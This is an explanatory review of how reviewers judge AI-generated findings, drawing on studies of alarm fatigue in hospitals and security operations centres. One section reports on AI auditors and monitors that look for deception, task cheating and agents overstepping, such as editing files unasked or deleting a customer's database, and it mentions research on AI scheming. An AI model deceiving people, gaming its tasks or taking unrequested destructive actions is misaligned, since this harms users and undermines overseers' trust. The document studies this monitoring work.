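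Her objection is convincing against overall quality scores, but weaker against specific claims. A reader can check a flag such as "The text says 500 steps and the table says 1,000" in a minute, and it makes no claim about the paper's value. Counting such flags would be a poor way to filter papers. Bianchi and colleagues' system reported at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 papers, so rejecting every flagged paper would have excluded almost all of them.

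Some evidence also suggests that flags can direct attention well. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and other tools of their choice. But the researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so a higher share of the flags were real than would be on a typical page.

Hullman would allow AI in reviewing, but she asks developers to specify what each signal measures, what it is evidence of, which decision it should inform and how it could mislead. In her example, based on a model of psychology studies, knowing whether a result had replicated helped to judge how strong the effect was relative to the noise, but it did not improve decisions about whether the effect's reported direction was correct.

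### AI judges of model behaviour

Developers also use AI to search for bad behaviour in other AI models. Anthropic offers an open-source tool for this called Petri. One model, the auditor, holds simulated conversations with the model under test. Another, the judge, scores the transcripts for problems such as deception, and the tool passes the most concerning transcripts to people. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

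On some tasks, AI judges agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators decided whether 90 responses broke specific rules. Pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time (kappa 0.76), and the AI judge agreed with annotators 87% of the time (kappa 0.71).

How well AI judges appear to perform can depend on which person they are compared with. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), two people classified 100 decisions by AI models and agreed on 76. A panel of AI judges agreed with one of them on 76 and with the other on 90. With only one annotator, the panel could have looked either mediocre or very good.

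Agreement was much lower when the concept was vague or politically loaded. Two annotators who rated AI responses for authoritarian attitudes in *AuAu* (2026) initially scored 0.23 to 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa. They resolved conflicts through discussion where possible. In *SciIntBench* (2026), three people gave the same label to 88% of 997 responses about research misconduct. People and AI judges agreed least when the prompt hid the improper request.

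Deception is particularly difficult. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compared an AI monitor with the majority view of human annotators, leaving out responses that people labelled unclear. The monitor had a precision of 94% and a sensitivity of 89%. But judging by its other scores, it also flagged 11% of the honest responses, and about two-thirds of the sample was deceptive. If only 1% of responses were deceptive, the same error rates would give a precision of about 7%.

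Three other AI judges assessed 600 responses using the same instructions as that monitor, and agreed with it on 70% to 82% of the responses (kappa 0.39 to 0.63). The responses had no independent answer key, so the comparison doesn't show which judge was right.

Sometimes reviewers disagree about a finding because they apply different rules. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tested a judge that flags agents for changing files when the user has only asked a question. A human checker, who could not see the judge's verdicts, agreed with seven out of ten. The checker had ignored edits that seemed unimportant, but the written rule covered any edit. The judge had applied the rule correctly, but a developer looking for harmful behaviour might still see no need to act on the disputed findings.

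### Why one odd transcript is not a pattern

A transcript that everyone agrees looks deceptive may still not represent the model's usual behaviour. Suppose a model produces a deceptive-looking conversation by accident once in 200 audits. In 1,500 audits it would produce about seven or eight, and a tool that shows the most concerning transcripts first would put these at the top.

The number of audits can also exaggerate the amount of evidence. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to run 1,500 audits of each model, made up of 100 conversations for each of 15 types of failure. Scores within a type tended to be similar, so the conversations were not independent. If the correlation within each type were 0.1, the 1,500 audits would give about as much information on the average score as 138 independent ones:

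1,500 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 138

The simulated setting may also affect what the model does. What an auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives, according to the full title of *Audit tools of the trade* (2026). Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real codebases, tool definitions and instructions. This raised the transcripts' average score on a test of how well they pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often the models cheated on their tasks. An unrealistic audit therefore does not necessarily produce a misleading rate.

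*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that both relied too much on anecdotes and that researchers tended to see what they hoped or feared to find. It does not claim that scheming is impossible, and it acknowledges that some studies avoid these problems.

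The evidence needed depends on the claim. One genuine transcript of an agent deleting a customer's database shows that the agent can do this, and may justify an immediate fix. A claim that the agent tends to delete databases needs repeated tests with new prompts, as in DISCO, and a comparison with how often the agent behaves normally in similar situations.

### Making a finding easier to judge

A report of a contradiction should quote both passages, with enough surrounding text to show dates, exceptions and whom each passage covers. A summary can omit the detail that resolves the conflict. The annotators who built the Wikipedia test set also saw arguments for and against each fact being inconsistent, which gave them a reason to look for innocent explanations.

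The report should also include what would make the claim false. For the two discrimination forms, it could read, "These policies conflict unless the forms are the same or an employee may file both." The reviewer can then check those two conditions. For a model transcript, a written rule serves the same purpose if it gives borderline examples and specifies whether trivial cases count.

A document's author can often answer such questions fastest. The university's staff would know whether they had renamed the form, and a paper's author can explain an unusual symbol. But authors may defend their mistakes, and each question takes up their time, so the agent should first check whether the document already contains the answer.

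If several judges assess a finding separately before discussing it, their disagreement can show that the finding is debatable. Recording only the final consensus hides that disagreement. AI judges often make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) found that AI judges agreed more when they saw how people had rated other responses in the same situation. Showing them these ratings helps if the ratings reflect the standard the organisation wants, but it also makes the judges less independent.

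When doubt remains, a probability is more useful than a verdict. CLAIRE gives each fact a score from 0 to 1 so that editors can start with the most likely problems. On the Wikipedia test set, it scored a randomly chosen inconsistent fact above a consistent one about 75% of the time. However, the scores are not necessarily accurate probabilities. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, they clustered near 0 and 1 even though many of the judgements were wrong. A team can correct this by checking what share of past findings its reviewers confirmed at a given score, such as 0.8.

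The probability should also refer to a clear question. If one article gives a country's population as 4.8 million and another as 5 million, the evidence is clear and reviewers disagree only about whether rounding is acceptable. "Half of our reviewers would call this an error" is more accurate than "there is a 50% chance of an error", which suggests that more research might settle the question. A house rule on rounding would resolve this finding and every similar one on the list.

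## How reviewers respond when most alarms need no action

Somebody eventually has to read the findings, however well a team checks them. Most research on how people respond when most warnings are useless comes from hospitals, where the problem is called alarm fatigue. People may respond slowly because they are tired, distrust the alarms, are busy with something else or don't expect to find anything, and each of these causes would need a different remedy.

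### How many alarms a patient sets off

Devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, or about one every 105 seconds, and sometimes as many as 1,503 a day, according to research cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites a study with 950 to 987 a day. Outside intensive care, a child in hospital can set off up to 152 a day, according to *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019).

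Estimates of how many of these alarms are false vary far more. Lu and colleagues cite one study in which 15.3% were false and another in which 43.6% were. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (Sowan, Staggers and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 86% to 99.5%. The estimates differ mainly because some include non-actionable alarms as well as false ones.

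Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) measured both valid and actionable alarms at a children's hospital in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, and their results show how much the choice of measure matters. They called an alarm valid if it correctly identified the patient's condition, and a valid alarm actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation at the bedside, or should have done.

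| Alarms | Valid, intensive care | Actionable, intensive care | Valid, ward | Actionable, ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen | 83% | 39% | 24% | 2% |
| Heart rate | 95% | 1% | 87% | 0% |
| Breathing rate | 81% | 14% | 48% | 1% |
| All types | 76% | 13% | 39% | 1% |

In intensive care, 24% of the alarms were therefore false, while 87% needed no action. On the ward, three-quarters of the blood oxygen alarms were false, so a better sensor might remove many of them. A better sensor would hardly reduce the heart rate alarms in intensive care, since almost all of those were correct and almost none needed a response.

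Even studies that count the same thing disagree, partly because they cover different patients. Paine, Goel and colleagues, in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, reviewed 24 observational studies published up to April 2015. The share of alarms that were actionable ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care and from 20% to 36% on adult wards. Often one person decided which alarms were actionable, and nobody checked whether a second person would agree. The studies measured validity in such different ways that Paine and colleagues did not report it separately.

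Many alarms also end before anyone could respond. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who waited half a minute before getting up would avoid most of the trips and would usually find that waiting had done no harm.

### Filming nurses' responses

To find out whether non-actionable alarms slow nurses down, Bonafide and colleagues placed up to six small cameras in each of 40 patients' rooms. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, half in intensive care and half on a general ward. When an alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, they timed how long a nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door. For each alarm, they also counted the non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

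The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to half, and then three-quarters, of the alarms:

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, half | Intensive care, three-quarters | Ward, half | Ward, three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

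In intensive care, the median response time was ten times longer after 80 or more non-actionable alarms than after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. A statistical model of the whole distribution estimated that response times roughly tripled in intensive care, from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes, and doubled on the ward, from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes. The highest group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms, and the differences between the middle and highest groups were not statistically significant.

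Bonafide and colleagues found an association, which they say is consistent with alarm fatigue but needs further research. They had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or how ill a patient was. A nurse may have responded slowly to a patient with 80 alarms because she had just checked that patient several times. The nurses also knew they were being filmed, and four said this made them respond faster.

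Nearly all the alarms were non-actionable, so the study cannot separate their effect from the effect of alarms in general. The only other study that Paine and colleagues found on this question suggests that the total number of alarms affects response time. On an adult ward, nurses took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to respond to those with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no detectable difference.

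### Knowing which alarms matter

A slow response does no harm if the alarm needs no action. Bonafide and colleagues timed responses to alarms of any type that could be critical, but few of those alarms needed action. Their larger study, published in 2017, looked at actionable alarms separately. It covered 100 children and 38 nurses over 551 hours. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*.

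*How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable. Bonafide concluded that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. They also responded faster when the child had no family at the bedside, which makes sense because a parent can call for help.

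Fifty alarms is a small sample, and an average can hide one dangerous delay. The result may also be partly circular, because a nurse who arrives quickly may find something to treat, while a problem that passes before she arrives may look as if it never needed treatment. Still, the result is the best evidence here that people can ignore most alarms and still respond to the important ones.

Other results from the study are more consistent with fatigue. Nurses responded slightly more slowly with each hour of a shift, and those with less than a year of experience responded faster than their colleagues. Experienced nurses may have learned to distrust the alarms, or they may have become better at telling which ones can wait.

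### Unreliable alarms and rare targets in the laboratory

In a laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, interrupted volunteers during a demanding task with alarms set to be right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the volunteers matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when 25% of the alarms were right, they responded to about 25% of all alarms. Most of the others responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

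Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms look alike. If ten of 100 alarms are real, someone who responds to ten at random will catch one real problem on average and miss nine. Someone who can tell the alarms apart could respond to ten and catch most of the real problems, as the nurses in the 2017 study seem to have done.

How often hospital staff respond to alarms depends on more than the share that need action. Paine and colleagues list two studies in which a similar share of alarms was actionable, 22% on an adult ward and 25% in an adult intensive care unit. Nurses responded to 47% of the alarms on the ward and 93% in intensive care. They probably also consider the harm that could follow if they don't respond, which is usually worse for a patient in intensive care.

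Even people who do look can miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As targets become rarer, people tend to stop searching sooner and to want more evidence before reporting one.

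Some of those misses were probably slips. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their previous answer, the effect largely disappeared. After a long run of empty pictures, people had been pressing "no" too quickly and noticing the mistake a moment later. The effect may therefore be smaller in work where reviewers can correct their answers.

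### Four reasons for a weak response

These studies describe at least four mechanisms. One is learned distrust, in which people stop believing an alarm because it has been wrong or useless before, and may keep ignoring it after it improves. Harlem Hospital Center in New York cut alarms in its intensive care unit from 4.5 to about 1.3 per patient per hour, according to MDedge's *Alarm reductions don't improve ICU response times* (2017). But the share of alarms that staff responded to within a minute fell from 60% one month into the programme to 12% after four months. Afua Kunadu, who presented the results, blamed years of conditioning. That would explain why responses did not improve, but not why they became so much worse. The unit also had no comparison group.

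If alarms arrive faster than staff can deal with them, some have to wait, even if every alarm is correct and staff trust them all. Overload of this kind could explain the results of the adult ward study, where response times depended on the total number of alarms and not on the number of false ones. According to the review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, responding to alarms takes up 35% of a nurse's working time in intensive care.

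Responding to an alarm disrupts whatever the person was doing before. A nurse who leaves one patient to check on another has to remember where she stopped, even if she dismissed the alarm in only seconds. The disruption depends on when alarms arrive as well as how many there are.

People who do investigate look less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. This explains the results of the picture searches, and measuring how long a nurse takes to reach the bedside would not detect it.

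Equipment can cause similar behaviour. Sowan and colleagues gave 30 intensive care nurses 40 common tasks on the monitors their units used every day. Only half could troubleshoot a false heart-rhythm alarm, and only four could adjust the brightness of the screen. A nurse who silences an alarm and walks away may do so because she doesn't know how to fix its cause, not because she is tired or distrustful.

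### What security analysts mean by a false positive

Analysts in security operations centres also face a queue in which few alarms need action. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The figure in the title is an estimate by one lead analyst, who said that 99% of the alarms at their centre were false positives but that staff "still have to look at them".

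The interviews showed that analysts use "false positive" both for alarms that are wrong and for correct alarms that need no action. One interviewee had a customer who sold furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off a false alarm for a database attack. Another security tool kept reporting outdated versions of Java, which attackers can exploit. Those alarms were correct, but many companies knowingly keep old versions because other software depends on them. One interviewee said that correct alarms of this kind, called benign triggers, make up most of what a centre receives.

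At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, the false share depends almost entirely on this choice of definition:

| What counts as a real alert | Share of alerts that are "false" |
|---|---|
| Only successful attacks | 99.99% |
| Successful attacks and failed attempts | 73% |
| Anything with a known cause, including benign triggers | At most 24% |

The first row resembles the analyst's 99%, and the last is closer to what an engineer would want to know about the detector.

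Analysts have reasons to put up with many of these alarms. They could not switch off the rule behind the drop-table alarm, because it also detects real attacks on databases. Some rules are deliberately broad so that they catch new variants of an attack. Analysts at companies that monitor other organisations' networks also tend to report anything suspicious, because a missed attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem, which makes more sense if most of the useless alarms are benign triggers.

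Analysts often need to know the organisation to recognise a benign trigger. One team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and the networking team at the next desk hadn't known about it either.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. They correctly judged whether an alarm indicated a real security problem in 83% of cases, but could rarely give a correct justification. This suggests that they relied on knowledge they could not easily put into words. The 83% figure does not separate missed problems from false alarms judged to be real, although these two errors have very different consequences.

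### Evidence of harm

In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor in serious incidents related to alarms. Sowan and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration has also attributed deaths to it. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (Ali and Alharbi, 2024) describes a case from as early as 1974, in which a patient suffered a burn after a nurse ignored the alarm on a hypothermia machine.

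A similar case occurred in computer security in 2013, when attackers installed malware on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A new detection tool raised an alarm, and the company's security team in Bangalore passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say teams commonly do this because false alarms make them reluctant to let a tool act alone.

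Such cases show that people ignore alarms that matter, but they are weak evidence that earlier useless alarms were the cause. Investigators start from a disaster and work backwards, so they make no comparison with units where staff heard fewer alarms, and they leave out the many times somebody ignored an alarm and nothing happened. The Target alarm might have failed for other reasons, such as a poor handover between the two teams. Paine and colleagues' review includes two studies that linked the number of alarms to response times, but neither established that patients came to more harm.

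Staff can still notice attacks when the queue is long. The supercomputing centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day from 2018 to 2022, yet staff detected most of the successful attacks in its records on the same day. Those records can include only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. Of the 11 successful attacks in those four years, four could not have been detected from the network alerts, even if staff had reviewed every one.

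Ali and Alharbi surveyed 216 nurses at two Saudi hospitals and measured their self-reported alarm fatigue on a scale from 0 to 52. The average score was 27.6 among nurses who said fewer than 30% of their alarms were non-actionable, and 35.4 among those who said more than 70% were. More than half of the nurses said false alarms had reduced their trust, and about two-thirds said they muted or turned off persistent alarms.

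However, the same nurses estimated both the share of useless alarms and their own fatigue, and an exhausted nurse may well overestimate the share. The survey did not time their responses, and it found no relationship between fatigue and experience, whereas in the Philadelphia videos the least experienced nurses responded fastest. The hospitals and methods differ, but the contrast suggests that a fatigue score may not predict well how a nurse responds to alarms.

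The evidence from computer security is little better. Ndichu and colleagues propose three measures of alert fatigue that do not depend on how analysts feel: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the false positive rate, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. But the research evidence they cite for the fall in accuracy is Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews, which record what analysts believe.

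### Reviewing an AI finding is not like hearing an alarm

A nurse can often judge an alarm by glancing at the patient, but a reviewer may need half an hour to check a suspected software flaw, and curl's maintainers have needed hours or days. At half an hour each, 16 findings fill a working day, so it takes far fewer findings to overload a reviewer than alarms to overload a nurse. Reviewers could also grow distrustful more slowly because they each see fewer findings, but each useless one takes longer to check and may be easier to remember.

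Agents' findings are also less urgent than hospital alarms. Most contradictions between policies can wait a week, and even a software vulnerability rarely needs an answer within minutes. Reviewers can therefore read findings at a set time, which avoids much of the disruption of being interrupted, unless the agent sends each finding as a separate message. The hospital studies mainly measured response time, which is of little use for judging this kind of work. The number of real findings that reviewers reject or never open matters more.

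Unlike a hospital alarm, an AI finding also comes with quoted evidence, technical vocabulary and often a proposed fix, all of which can be convincing even when the finding is wrong. The hospital studies are mostly about people who fail to respond to a warning, but a reviewer of AI findings can also make the opposite mistake and believe a false one. In the OSS Scanner batch, accepting the fix for the one completely wrong finding would have put a vulnerability into curl. A reviewer who is persuaded by a polished report might also dismiss a real flaw because its report is clumsily written.

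Learned distrust probably carries over, because it depends on the source's record, not the form of the warning, and it may extend to everything from that source. A maintainer who has read 20 invented reports from AI tools has some reason to doubt the next one, even if a much better model wrote it. Busy security analysts already skim by severity or write rules that suppress whole categories of alerts, according to Ndichu and colleagues. Reviewers of AI findings could easily do the same, and skimming by severity would work badly if the model overrates the severity of most of its findings.

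The nurses in Philadelphia protected patients by using what they knew about the child and the kind of alarm to tell which alarms mattered. This skill may be harder to apply to AI findings, because only some reviewers have similar knowledge, such as a project's maintainer or an analyst who has worked at one company for years. An outside contractor who checks findings from dozens of unfamiliar codebases lacks it, as does an auditor who is new to an organisation's policies. These reviewers will have to rely more on the text of the finding, which is the part most likely to mislead them.

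Low expectation is the hardest mechanism to judge. Reading a report is slower and more deliberate than scanning a picture, and a reviewer can usually reopen a closed finding, so the miss rate may be lower than in the laboratory. But even a modest effect could leave many problems uncorrected. The earlier search flagged 90 of 100 real problems along with 999 false ones. A reviewer who rejected every finding unread would be right 92% of the time, so a high accuracy score would not show that the reviewer was paying attention. If the reviewer read them all but wrongly rejected 30% of the real ones, 27 of the 90 would be lost, and only 63% of the problems would be corrected despite the search's 90% sensitivity.

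## Filtering, grouping and ranking alarms

Hospitals and security teams usually fight alarm fatigue by sending people fewer alarms. They can stop some alarms from sounding, combine related ones or put the most urgent first. Counting alarms before and after such a change is easier than finding out whether it hid an alarm that somebody needed, and many studies don't try to find out.

### Wider limits and short delays

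A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the patient's finger, estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. It sounds an alarm when the reading falls below a limit, often 90%. A hospital can lower the limit, or have the monitor wait a few seconds so that brief dips don't set off the alarm.

*Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* (Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully, 2016) applied different alarm settings to the recorded readings of 962 patients. Moving from a 90% limit with a 15-second delay to an 88% limit with a 25-second delay would have cut alarms by 62%. The share of alarms caused by dips that ended within a minute would also have fallen, from 71% to 27%. But the study only simulated and counted alarms, so it doesn't establish whether patients would have come to harm.

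A much older randomised trial did measure what happened to patients. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1997), in *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia*, compared two limits in a recovery room, where patients wake up after surgery:

| | Limit of 90% | Limit of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 320 | 327 |
| Alarms | 1,007 | 395 |
| Share of alarms that were false | 33% | 28% |
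| Patients at or below 90% oxygen for over a minute | 11% | 20% |
| Patients at or below 85% oxygen | 2% | 6% |

The lower limit cut alarms by 61%, but about three times as many patients had seriously low oxygen. It also hardly changed the share of alarms that were false, because most of the alarms it prevented would have been correct. Presumably a nurse who hears an alarm at 89% can wake the patient or give oxygen before the level falls further, so an alarm that looks trivial afterwards may have prevented a serious drop.

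Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman calculated that keeping the 90% limit and adding a 15-second delay would have removed 60% of the alarms, almost as many as the lower limit did, but they did not test the delay on patients. A delay seems safer than a lower limit because it holds back each warning by only 15 seconds, while lowering the limit to 85% could hold one back by many minutes if the patient's oxygen falls slowly.

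How well each change works depends on the measurement. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates the largest possible reductions from slightly wider limits and a ten-second delay:

| Alarm | Wider limit | Delay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen (90% to 88%) | 30% | 42% | 55% |
| Low blood pressure (80 to 75 mmHg) | 68% | 11% | 72% |
| Slow heart rate (40 to 35 beats a minute) | 8% | 55% | 97% |

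These are also only alarm counts, and the true reductions would probably be smaller.

The right limit also depends on who responds to the alarm. *A critical assessment of monitoring practices, patient deterioration, and alarm fatigue* argues that a 90% oxygen limit makes sense in an operating room, where a specialist can act on an early warning. On general wards, it sets off many false alarms when patients move, and many correct ones when sleeping patients briefly stop breathing and recover on their own. One large hospital uses a limit of about 80% for patients after surgery, according to *Research and clinical implications of emerging evidence*. The recovery room trial doesn't show whether that limit is safe on a ward, where more time has usually passed since the patient's anaesthetic.

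Setting alarms to sound earlier doesn't always protect patients better. *Do higher alarm thresholds for arterial blood pressure lead to less perioperative hypotension*, a study of 4,222 patients, compared the periods before and after a hospital made its low-pressure alarms sound earlier during anaesthesia. After the change, the risk of ever falling below a dangerous pressure was 16% lower, but the average share of low readings was the same. In operations where low pressure was already common, patients had more of it than before. The researchers suggest that anaesthetists may have turned off an alarm that now sounded too often. Other changes at the hospital between the two periods could also explain the result.

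### Settings fitted to the patient

In Lansdowne and colleagues' data, 10% of the patients produced 57% of the alarms at the first setting. Adjusting the limits for only those patients might be enough, but a nurse would have to keep readjusting them as each patient's condition changed, because the alarms came in bursts and 61% of three-hour periods had none.

*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* tested adjusted settings in a simulator, where thirty nurses and nursing assistants cared for three mannequins. Half of the participants heard 18 alarms under the default settings. The others heard 11, because the researchers had removed seven that required no action. The group with fewer alarms dealt with 87% of them, compared with 69% in the default group, and handled 2.6% of those wrongly, compared with 9.5%. It also reported a lower workload.

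The higher response rate is less impressive than it looks because participants dealt with fewer alarms overall, about 12 under the default settings and between nine and ten under the modified ones. Only eight alarms in each version needed action, and the percentages don't show how many of those eight participants missed. The researchers also knew in advance which alarms were useless, so the experiment could not test the main danger of adjusting the settings, which is removing an alarm that turns out to matter.

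Results from real hospitals are mixed. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine intensive care studies. In one, adjusting the heart and breathing rate limits by about 15% to suit the patient cut non-actionable alarms by up to 43%. In another, individual limits increased the total number of alarms. An earlier meta-analysis cited in the review found that alarm management had only a small overall effect on the number of alarms. The nine studies rarely measured what happened to patients.

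### Switching alarms off

*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes a project that changed the default alarm settings in a 20-bed intensive care unit and gave the nurses extra training on the monitors. Alarms fell by a third, from 88 to 59 per patient per day. More than 90% of the drop came from alarm types that the team had switched off, mostly those for extra heartbeats. Oxygen alarms did not fall, even though the monitors now averaged the readings over ten seconds. The nurses' attitudes to alarms barely changed, and the team did not measure patient outcomes.

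In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to patients when wards use fewer bed and chair alarms, which sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up. They randomly assigned 18 hospital wards in Melbourne to reduce their use of these alarms or stop using them. Before the trial, a committee from the hospitals decided that the alarms would be worth their cost only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 patient-days.

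On the wards that cut back, the estimated increase was 0.2 falls per 1,000 patient-days, with an upper limit just under two, so cutting back narrowly passed the test. On the wards told to stop, the estimated increase was 0.9, with an upper limit of 3.7, so the trial could not rule out an important rise in falls. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less.

Staff could still use an alarm if they thought a patient needed one, and wards often missed their targets. The result is therefore evidence for letting nurses decide who needs an alarm, but weaker evidence about removing alarms by a fixed rule. Trials like this one are unusual. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and found little direct evidence on whether quieter units monitor patients better.

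### Using context to judge an alarm

A monitor could also take account of what is happening around the patient. The algorithm in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* estimates the probability that an alarm is false by giving equal weight to four signs: the state of the sensor's battery, how long ago staff replaced the electrodes, whether the patient has left the bed and whether the patient has turned over.

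The algorithm attaches the probability to the alarm and lets the alarm through, so it can't silence the alarm for a real emergency. But it doesn't reduce the number of alarms. The researchers tested it on four patients in a simulated intensive care unit, so nobody knows how nurses would respond to the labels. A label could also mislead them, because patients are sometimes restless when something is wrong.

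### Exclusion rules and why they pile up

Security teams use detection rules, which are standing searches of an organisation's logs. One rule raises an alert when an important scheduled task in Windows is deleted. Upgrades to Microsoft's Defender antivirus program delete and recreate such tasks, so each upgrade set off an alert. The rule's maintainers stopped these alerts by excluding deletions made by the computer's own account.

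Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied what becomes of such exclusions. They analysed 8,234 changes to the logic of rules in SigmaHQ, a public collection that many organisations draw on, over nine years:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes that added exclusions | 1,642 |
| Changes that withdrew exclusions | 304 |
| Rules that ended with more exclusions than they started with | 481 |
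| Rules that ended with fewer | 37 |
| Exclusions still in force after three years | 87% |

The counts come from an automatic test that compares each version of a rule with the next. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 48 of 58 detected additions were genuine, which suggests a true total of around 1,360.

Exclusions probably build up because people have more reason to add them than to remove them. Someone interrupted by a false alarm can stop it by adding one line. The rule then raises no alarms about the excluded activity, so nothing prompts anyone to reconsider the exclusion. To remove it safely, somebody would have to work out why it exists and whether the reason still applies, and nobody is assigned to do that. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose this explanation but did not test it directly.

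The timing fits, since about three-quarters of the removals happened within a year and very few happened after two years. Maintainers also did not seem to pay more attention to the riskiest exclusions. Exclusions on the only rule for an attack technique lasted as long as those on rules with backups.

Even a careful maintainer can leave a wide gap in what a rule detects. One rule looks for programs that load a Windows component that ransomware often uses just before encrypting files. In October 2022, its maintainers excluded everything in the Program Files folders, with a comment asking users to replace the folders with the specific programs they run. The exclusion was still there three and a half years later. By then, maintainers had added 27 exclusions to the rule and removed only three, each time rewriting the same exclusion in another form.

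Attackers can exploit some exclusions. An attacker with no special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on file paths by choosing the right filename. But Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied edits to a public collection, not alerts or attacks at any organisation, so their figures don't show how many false alarms the exclusions prevented or how many attacks they hid.

They suggest giving each exclusion a review date and warning maintainers when an exclusion would weaken the only rule for a technique. They would start any review with exclusions that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy. These make up 657 of the 5,336 exclusions based on file paths (12%), so reviewing them is much more realistic than reviewing the full set.

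### Grouping alerts into cases

Grouping alarms shortens the queue without discarding any of them, at least in principle. In the 2021 break-in at the supercomputing centre, combining the repeated login alerts into one case would have cut the list from 1,101 entries to 33.

Software can group alerts by machine, by stage of an attack or by how similar they are. One research tool, DeepCASE, groups sequences of alerts from the same device and sets priorities based on an analyst's earlier decisions. Another, MATE, builds cases from the attacker's apparent goals, but its developers tested its ranking on only two example cases, according to *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026).

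Dhananjeyan and Kumaran say that DeepCASE lets analysts inspect far fewer events, which is again a measure of volume. Closing a case closes every alert in it, so an analyst can dismiss one real attack along with 50 harmless alerts.

### Risk-based alerting

Some attacks produce only weak signals. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but together on one computer within a day they could mean that malware is stealing data. In risk-based alerting, each signal adds points to a score for the user or machine, and the system alerts an analyst only when the score passes a threshold. Companies have reported large benefits, with one saying its false positive rate fell from 78% to 48%, but these reports come from organisations that chose to publicise their results.

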